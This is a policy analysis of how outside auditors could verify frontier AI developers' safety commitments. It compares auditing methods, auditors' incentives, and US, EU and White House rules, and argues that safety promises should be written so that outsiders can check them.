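Such a review could draw on four kinds of information. Structural information, such as organization charts, describes how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports, shows how it carries out those plans. Operational information comes from asking staff what happens in practice, and technical information comes from the models, code and monitoring systems. Homewood and colleagues combine these into three packages.

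| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with experts in each field |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus interviews | All four kinds |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |

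The minimalist package would do little for outsiders. They would not learn whether the company had passed the review, and the reviewer would have seen mainly how the company intended to behave. The package might still help the company's board, and a cautious company might accept it as a first step.

Employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't reported to their managers. Others may say less when they know someone is writing a report.

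Vague frameworks are hard for reviewers as well as readers to interpret. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating the framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer would first have had to decide whether the safeguards were required only for a model with long-range autonomy, and that decision could have determined whether OpenAI passed. If the company and the reviewer settle such questions privately, the public can't tell how much of the framework the controls leave out. The company should therefore publish the list of controls before the review begins, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

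### Ways to check without publishing

The simplest method is to write two versions of a report, a full one for the reviewer and a redacted one for everyone else. METR judges the redactions by how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether those reasons outweigh the public's interest in knowing, and whether the hidden material affects any disagreement between METR and the company. Anthropic also marked each removal where it occurred, so readers could see that the rest of the text was complete. This method works less well when the company makes the final decision about what to remove. A regulator or government institute that read both versions could at least tell the public whether the reviewer had described both fairly.

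Some checks require access to the model itself, perhaps years later. A developer could place a copy of a model or safeguard in escrow with a third party, as patent applicants do with biological material. A copy of Anthropic's first classifiers, for instance, would let an auditor check that the current ones are at least as robust. But every extra copy of a model's full weights is another target for thieves. A developer could instead keep the weights and deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if the file were altered. An inspector could later use the hash to confirm that the developer had handed over the original file. The developer would also have to promise to keep the weights for a stated period, because the hash would be useless without them.

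Confidential computing helps when the developer doesn't want to reveal its model and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal its test questions. Each loads its part into a secure enclave, an area of a chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results. This would be useful for OpenAI's private variant of ExploitBench, whose questions lose their value if they leak. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried the approach with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that weren't in production. The chip can show which program ran on which files, but not whether the questions were good, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

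An auditor must also establish that the tested model is the one the public gets. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures, which means sending the same prompts to both models many times and comparing how often each answer comes back. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a particular prompt 70% of the time and a modified version does so 60% of the time. With that prompt alone, the auditor would need about 360 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using many prompts makes the test more sensitive. The test can show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. A company could also run the audited model with weaker filters, so the auditor has to check the filters and settings too, and repeat the comparison after the audit.

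### The encryption flaws of December 2026

In early December 2026, governments asked the public to believe a technical claim that almost nobody could check. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, but didn't say what they were. A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported the warning. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses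 while testing unreleased models and were withholding their methods.

Secrecy seems right here, at least until people have replaced the affected systems. The public also has better evidence than a company's word, since an expert agency that didn't make the discovery has vouched for it. But that evidence is limited, because the remarks Martin reports don't explain how the NCSC satisfied itself, and the NCSC works closely with the NSA and depends on it for the information.

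Whitehouse also stressed that there was no immediate threat. An expert can establish that a mathematical attack works, but can only forecast whether criminals will soon find it. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Confidential review therefore deserves less trust on how immediate the threat is than on whether the attack works.

Cryptographers could in principle check some attacks without learning the method. If an attack forges digital signatures, for example, a sceptic could create a new key pair, send the companies the public key and a message, and ask them to forge a signature. Anyone could confirm the forgery, but the test would reveal which algorithm is weak, so it would have to be private, preferably with cryptographers from several countries present. The companies could also publish hashes of their papers now and the papers themselves once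 the danger has passed, which would show what they knew in December.

Few safety commitments are this easy to check. A company can show that it has broken something by breaking it again, but no single demonstration shows that a safeguard will hold. For most commitments, confidential review depends more on the reviewer's judgement, so the reviewer's incentives matter more.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

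The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. About half of the 473 plants in the experiment went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

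The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants then reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

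Because Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But its results make it hard to argue that professional pride will keep auditors honest when the client picks and pays them. In a similar arrangement for AI, developers would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would assign the auditor and have a second team repeat some of the work. Even light rechecking would deter falsification. If an auditor falsified five of fifty results, a second team repeating five at random would have about a 42% chance of checking at least one of the false ones.

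This is harder with AI audits than with pollution readings. An engineer can measure a chimney again the same week and get a comparable number, but much of an AI audit is judgement. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, so a random draw would often pick someone with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills. They list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers, but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best. They do want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and they want waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers.

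METR's position shows that auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but it needs a developer's permission to do such work, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The Gujarat auditors didn't have to worry about access, because the law required the plants to have audits. AI auditors would need a comparable right of access, whoever pays them.

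Even an honest auditor with full access can check the wrong things. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

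Scope is therefore as important as payment, and a company that can narrow the scope partway through an audit has considerable control over the result. Anthropic could drop the computing check because its arrangement with METR was voluntary. An audit contract could let the auditor widen the inquiry when something looks wrong. It could also require the final report to list every check the company refused or withdrew.

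## What laws and agreements now demand

Several laws now require AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and Illinois also requires an annual outside audit. But even an auditor with full access can verify little in a framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards. The main question about each law is therefore whether it requires developers to write commitments that an outsider could check. The clearest such requirement was in a California bill that never took effect.

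### The clause in California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol much like today's frameworks. The protocol had to state its compliance requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail "to allow the developer or a third party to readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

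This standard is very close to the one patent law suggests. "Objective" corresponds to the definiteness requirement, the demand for detail resembles enablement, and "readily" limits effort, much as courts do when they rule out undue experimentation. The safeguards clause in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which OpenAI itself called ambiguous, would probably have failed this test.

Read literally, the word "or" in the clause would have allowed a protocol that only the developer's own staff could check. Replacing it with "and" would have removed the ambiguity. Even with "or", a court might have read the clause more strictly, because the rest of the bill relies on outsiders being able to check. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted material and reported any failure to comply, including any failure to carry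 out the protocol as written, which would have been impossible if only the developer could understand the protocol.

A second clause, this time with no "or", required developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure." The replication requirement covered the procedure, not the score, and developers had to keep the records but not publish them. The auditor could have seen them if the audit required it. The state's Attorney General had an express right to the full protocol and the full audit report, but not to the test records.

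The protocol also had to describe in detail when the developer would carry out a full shutdown, which included stopping training, and how the developer could change the protocol. Each year, a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance explaining how the officer had verified compliance.

The penalties were less well targeted, because the largest fines applied only if a violation caused harm or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines were up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. A developer that wrote a vague protocol and harmed nobody would not have faced them, although the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it to comply.

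Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses. The veto is therefore little evidence against the clause on checkable requirements, but it also means no court has had to decide what "readily ascertain" requires.

### What New York copied

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, borrowed from California's SB 1047. The version that the legislature first passed, which appears in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), used almost the same words as SB 1047 to require developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure.

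The clause on objective requirements was not carried over. The closest line is in the definition of a safety protocol, which had to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the law. In SB 1047 the third party's role was to check the developer, but here it was supposed to comply, even though the law placed no duties on third parties. This may be a drafting error, but a developer could have satisfied the line with a protocol that no outsider could check.

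New York also left out the requirement for an auditor, which weakened the clause on replication. The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could demand the protocol, but the law gave nobody outside the company an express right to see the test records. A developer would have had to write instructions that an outsider could follow, but could then have kept them in its own files. The instructions would have been disclosed, if at all, in an investigation or a lawsuit.

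The fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Unlike California's, they did not depend on anyone being harmed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amended version looks much more like the law California had passed in the meantime.

### SB 53 and the duty to keep one's own promises

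California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how severe it is.

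SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties, which SB 1047 also did. It has much less to say about how the company writes them. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the use of third parties to assess risks. A framework could cover that last topic by saying that the company consults outside experts where it finds this useful. The sentence would meet the requirement, and it is hard to imagine a breach of it. (The Seoul commitments had a similar gap.)

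Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The largest developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Readers can learn from a summary that a test took place and roughly what it found, but it rarely gives enough detail to repeat the test. The state's emergency services office also receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

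Legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. That leaves the Attorney General to discover breaches from public documents, incident reports and whistleblowers, whom the law protects. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban may prove more useful than the duty to comply with the framework, because a company can avoid breaking a vague framework but still has to be careful about what it tells the public it has done.

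New York's 2026 amendment brought the RAISE Act broadly into line with SB 53. From January 1, 2027, developers will have to publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. The amendment appears to have removed the duty to keep replicable test records, the only clause that required test descriptions an outsider could use. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days. It is also setting up an office to oversee developers, which could in time press them for clearer frameworks.

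### Illinois requires audits, and California registers auditors

Illinois went further than either state on checking. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which the governor signed in 2026, frontier developers must have an independent third-party audit every year. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also sets rules on the auditor's access, on keeping the results and on publishing them. Developers must publish a framework, update it annually and issue a report before they deploy a new or modified model. (The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group whose staff commented on the bill's wording, so it has reason to think well of it.)

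The coalition's account lists the topics that an Illinois framework must cover, including risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity and governance, but mentions no rule on how specific the promises must be. If no such rule exists, auditors will first have to turn each framework into a list of controls, and two auditors could draw up quite different lists. An annual audit should still expose a company that ignores a clear promise, whereas SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check for this.

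California's two 2026 laws focus on auditors rather than developers. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that would check developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so California will have audit standards but audits will remain voluntary. Illinois, which requires audits, would benefit from such standards.

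The register could keep out firms that sell easy approval. It could also burden small nonprofits and academic teams, depending on how the state defines an AI audit. If METR's review of a risk report counts as an audit, METR may have to register before doing such work in California.

Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent verification organizations and recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the state laws in its October 2026 report *Regulating the Frontier*.

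### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

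Under the safety chapter, each company writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The framework can describe the company's processes at a fairly high level, but it has to define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do, and the safeguards that go with them. Because the tiers are measurable, an outsider could judge whether a model had reached one. But the company still chooses where to set each tier, and the tier could measure the wrong thing.

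Before releasing a model, the company also sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The report includes evidence from the company's evaluations, including random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Under the code, evaluations should also be reproducible, so that other researchers using the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results. This is the closest existing provision to SB 1047's replication clause, and it is more demanding in one respect because it covers results as well as procedure.

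Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched early and publicly for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception could matter more than its drafters intended.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details. Europe thus relies on a government checker with privileged access. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion,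 the maximum is €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but a detailed U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines most of the ideas in the state laws. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with Democrat Lori Trahan and other members of both parties. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind.

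The bill would create two checks. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to publish a framework and hire a third party to audit its compliance every year. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate, and report at least every six months. Homewood and colleagues also distinguished reviews of compliance from reviews of adequacy.

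The text barely specifies how much detail developers must provide. A framework must include "information relating to" topics such as how the company sets thresholds, assesses its models, uses a third party and protects its weights. This is slightly firmer than SB 53 on outside checks, since it presumes that the company uses a third party. But a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set the minimum requirements by regulation within 180 days. Those regulations could revive SB 1047's clause with the "or" corrected, but they could equally repeat the list of topics and add nothing.

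The bill is far stricter about the checkers than about the companies they check. To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use, explain how it will keep them up to date, and show that its staff are qualified. The compliance auditor's report must set out its methods, the kind of information examined and any conflicts of interest. Readers might therefore learn more about the auditor's methods than about how the company tested its model.

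Both kinds of checker would have unredacted access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work. A developer could require a compliance auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. It could impose only narrowly tailored security rules on an IVO, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. Such a law would have made it much harder for Anthropic to drop the computing check from METR's assessment.

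The bill's rules on payment are weaker. A developer and its compliance auditor could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there, and an auditor with a fixed fee may still want to be hired again next year. For the largest companies, at least, the bill does include one remedy that worked in Gujarat, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

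IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

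The bill is vaguest about what the IVO is supposed to judge. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. But the bill doesn't specify how to compare the chance of a rare disaster with, say, faster drug discovery. Two competent IVOs could study the same evidence and disagree without either making an obvious mistake. The compliance audit has a clearer standard, although "substantially complied" is also open to dispute.

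Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill's text partly supports the complaint about records. Developers and IVOs would have to keep reports and supporting material for at least five years, but the bill has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to record tests in replicable detail as they happen. An auditor who arrives a year later may therefore find that nobody recorded the test settings. The regulations could also add this requirement.

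Federal emergency orders would have to be more precise than anything the bill requires of developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to specify the model, the conduct that creates the danger, the timetable for compliance, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Most developers' promises to pause leave out much the same details. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

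Breaking the rules on frameworks and audits could cost up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The maximum for violating an emergency order is $10 million a day.

The bill would also displace state law. Its preemption clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A federal audit mandate would replace Illinois's. If the federal regulations on frameworks were weak, states could not compensate with stricter rules on transparency or auditing.

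None of this is close to becoming law. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond its July 23 referral to two House committees. Other AI bills had cleared committee, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

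SB 1047, SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act share a weakness. Each lets a developer change its framework and publish the change up to 30 days later. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also require a justification, but none requires advance notice, so a company could drop a promise to pause just before having to keep it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary promises. "Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their most capable models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent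 external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The White House announced the first deadlines on December 3, when officials met the signatories (with SpaceX now representing xAI). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance by that date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

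These deadlines are easier to check than most of companies' earlier promises, but they are in a strange order. The auditor is due a month before the standards it would audit against. Those standards will be internal, so each company can write its own. The companies have set no date for auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so the board could meet to review compliance before the auditor has reported anything. The listed commitments also don't include naming the auditor, so a company could keep its word on December 31 without the public being able to confirm it.

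The accord also doesn't define who may serve as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An audit at any of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels would qualify. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the accord does leave this gap. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and reports that state what the assessor left out. The FRONTIER Act already contains versions of all three, so the signatories could adopt its terms in their contracts without waiting for Congress.

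In August the White House and the leading AI companies reviewed a government framework for evaluating AI models, but the White House declined to release it. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules." There may be good security reasons to hide particular test questions, but if the criteria are secret too, outsiders can't tell what a company has shown when it reports that its model went through government review.

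### The texts compared

The table leaves out California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Virginia's HB 797, which concern auditors and do not require developers to write checkable commitments.

| Instrument and status | Required detail | Checker | Access | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California; vetoed 2024 | Objective requirements that the developer or a third party can readily check; replicable test records | Annual independent auditor | Unredacted material as needed | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if harm or imminent danger |
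| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed in 2025 | Replicable test records; detailed testing procedure | State officials | Nearly unredacted protocol; no express right to test records | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended; applies from January 2027 | Broadly as in SB 53 | State officials | Published framework and reports to the state | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 53, California; in force since January 2026 | How the developer "approaches" listed topics | Attorney General; no audit | Published framework; risk summaries to the state | $1 million per violation |
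| SB 315, Illinois; signed 2026 | Framework on listed topics | Annual independent auditor | Set by the act | Not given in the Transparency Coalition's account |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice; fines possible since August 2026 | Measurable risk tiers; reproducible evaluations | AI Office; external evaluators, with exceptions | Full framework and model report to the AI Office; summaries for the public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
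| FRONTIER Act, US; in committee | Listed topics, with minimum requirements left to regulation | Annual auditor; licensed IVO for the largest developers | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord; signed September 2026 | Internal standards that each company writes | External auditor of the company's choice | Undefined | None |

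## Deciding whether checkable commitments should be compulsory

California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework. Unless the law also penalizes vague commitments, developers can lower their risk of a fine by writing commitments so vague that nobody could show they were broken.

### When vague wording is cheaper

Suppose a company is deciding how to word a commitment that it has a 20% chance of breaking, and it will be fined $1 million if the regulator proves a breach. The regulator can prove a breach half the time if the wording is specific, but only 5% of the time if it is vague. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000 for the specific wording and 0.2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10,000 for the vague wording.

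| Fine for a breach | Expected penalty, specific | Expected penalty, vague | Saved by being vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 | $900,000 |

Legislators who raise the fine tenfold also make vagueness ten times as valuable.

Vague wording also weakens the company's reason to keep its word. Suppose keeping the promise turns out to cost $200,000, while breaking it would cost an expected $500,000 under the specific wording but only $50,000 under the vague wording. A company that cared only about money would then keep the promise only if it were worded specifically.

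A separate penalty for uncheckable wording can reverse the choice. Say the regulator fines a company $200,000 for a commitment that no outsider could check, and spots such wording 90% of the time. That rate is plausible because the regulator only has to read the published text. The vague promise now costs an expected $10,000 + $180,000 = $190,000, so the specific one is cheaper. In general, specific wording is cheaper when

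*r* × *W* > *b* × *F* × (*s* − *v*),

where *W* is the penalty for the wording and *r* the chance of incurring it, *b* is the chance of a breach and *F* the fine for one, and *s* and *v* are the chances of proving a breach of the specific and the vague promise. In the example, *W* has to exceed $100,000. If the fine for a breach rises to $10 million, *W* has to exceed $1 million, so legislators should raise the two together.

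Patent examiners get a similar result without fines by rejecting an inadequate application until the applicant fixes it. A regulator could likewise return a vague framework. Courts could also read ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance policies. That rule would have helped the critics in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where there were two possible readings. It would do little for a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, because there is no stricter reading for a court to choose.

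The company could also promise nothing and risk no penalty. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that under California's SB 53 a big company could say, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A penalty for vague wording would make promising nothing more attractive, so the law would also have to list the subjects on which a company must make promises.

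The example leaves out reputation, which probably matters more than a $1 million fine to a company with over $500 million in revenue. But critics also need evidence before they can embarrass a company, so protecting its reputation is another reason for a company to word its commitments vaguely.

### Puffery and deception

American courts already treat precise and vague corporate statements differently. They generally don't let people sue over vague boasts, which they call "puffery", on the theory that no reasonable person relies on them. The health insurer Cigna told investors it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules. The government later found serious failures in its Medicare business and stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Investors sued, but in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) the federal appeals court in New York ruled against them because the statements were too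 generic to rely on. A developer that says it "maintains robust safeguards" could expect a similar defence to work.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It tends to leave puffery alone, but it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. This resembles patent law's requirement that inventors possess the invention when they file.

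The FTC's case against Zoom shows that precise promises are easier to enforce than vague ones. Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption, which means that only the people in a meeting can read its contents, but the FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could unlock meetings. The FTC would have had a much harder case if Zoom had promised only "strong security." The 2020 settlement imposed no fine, because the FTC can usually seek one only when a company breaks an earlier order, but it required Zoom to accept an independent security assessment every two years.

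Deception law therefore has the same weakness as the fine in the example. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance is a useful addition, but it also works best when a company's framework is clear enough for someone to show that the company misdescribed its compliance.

States can sometimes sue over a company's conduct instead of its statements. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs is suing OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and also wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Such a law covers unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, so a company can't escape it entirely by promising little. But a court has to decide after the event what fair conduct would have been.

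Regulators can be too vague as well. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order gave courts no definite standard to enforce. The FTC then began writing more specific orders. A statute that only told developers to write "sufficiently clear" commitments could be unenforceable for the same reason. Requiring each commitment to state its trigger, measure, responsible person, deadline, consequence and exceptions would be safer.

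### What a developer would get in return

Lawmakers could offer AI developers a benefit for making their safety commitments checkable. Patents work similarly, in that inventors get a temporary monopoly if they disclose how their invention works but can choose to keep it secret instead. Developers currently get little for making their commitments checkable, and doing so increases their risk of being caught breaking them.

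The strongest reward would be permission to release a model, which no developer could ignore. This is closest to the patent system, where an applicant with an inadequate disclosure gets nothing. However, a patent gives the inventor a right that nobody has by default, while a release permit gives back a freedom that the law has just taken away. Requiring a permit would also give officials a lot of power over a valuable product, and a slow review could delay a safe model. The requirement would not cover models that the company uses only internally unless the law said so.

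Protection from lawsuits might persuade companies that fear enormous damages to disclose more. But a company could earn immunity with a precise promise that protects nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most to gain, both oppose broad protection. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes "blanket safe harbors," and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) argues that compliance with federal rules should not even create a presumption against liability under state law. A more modest reward would let a company use a kept commitment as evidence that it took due care, while still allowing the court to decide that the commitment was too weak.

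Governments could instead buy only from developers with checkable commitments. OpenAI proposes a similar rule, which would ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. A purchasing rule is quicker to adopt than a licensing system, and companies that lie to win federal contracts can owe three times the government's losses. But the rule affects only companies that want the government's business, and an agency that depends on one supplier may waive it.

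Relying on reputation instead of compulsion costs the public nothing and helps careful companies that currently look the same as careless ones. Business customers and insurers might consider a simple public rating of how checkable each framework is. But companies that expect a bad rating won't volunteer for one, and those with the weakest safeguards are the most likely to stay out.

A bargain reaches only the companies that want the reward, but lawmakers can impose a duty instead. Companies that sell shares to the public must publish audited accounts because investors would otherwise bear risks they couldn't see. People who might die in an AI-assisted attack have a stronger claim to information than investors do, since they never chose to take the risk. Rewards are probably most useful for winning support for a duty, or for getting companies to do more than it requires.

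### Would companies promise less?

Developers already show some sign of separating what the law can enforce from what they hope to do. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that a new compliance framework would cover the law's requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practices should be. This is a sensible way to keep publishing ambitious ideas, but it may leave a company's most ambitious promises outside the document that the state can enforce.

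A stricter rule on wording would increase the temptation. One answer is to let developers publish aspirations freely, provided they label them as aspirations and do not count them towards the promises the law requires. Patents mark hypothetical experiments with a change of tense that many readers miss, so developers should use a plain label such as "goal, not commitment." The public would lose some vague promises, including some sincere ones, but it would at least know which promises remained.

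Companies might also promise whatever is easiest to check. A developer could commit to 3,000 hours of red-teaming, which an auditor can count, rather than to a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. The law could require the company to explain how each measure relates to the harm it is supposed to prevent, and a reviewer could judge that explanation separately from compliance. This would only partly solve the problem, because some of the most important work, such as finding out whether a model has hidden goals, may lack good measures for years. Managers may neglect that work if only measured promises carry penalties.

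The cost to small companies is easier to deal with. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the OpenAI document of the same name, warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" when a startup reaches the frontier. How much that matters depends on where the threshold is and who pays. Anthropic would apply its proposed duties only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and have either over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The cheapest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost $300,000–600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 6–12% for a startup with $5 million.

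Writing a checkable commitment costs far less than paying someone to check it. Regulators could therefore require a startup to state its triggers and deadlines long before they required it to hire an auditor.

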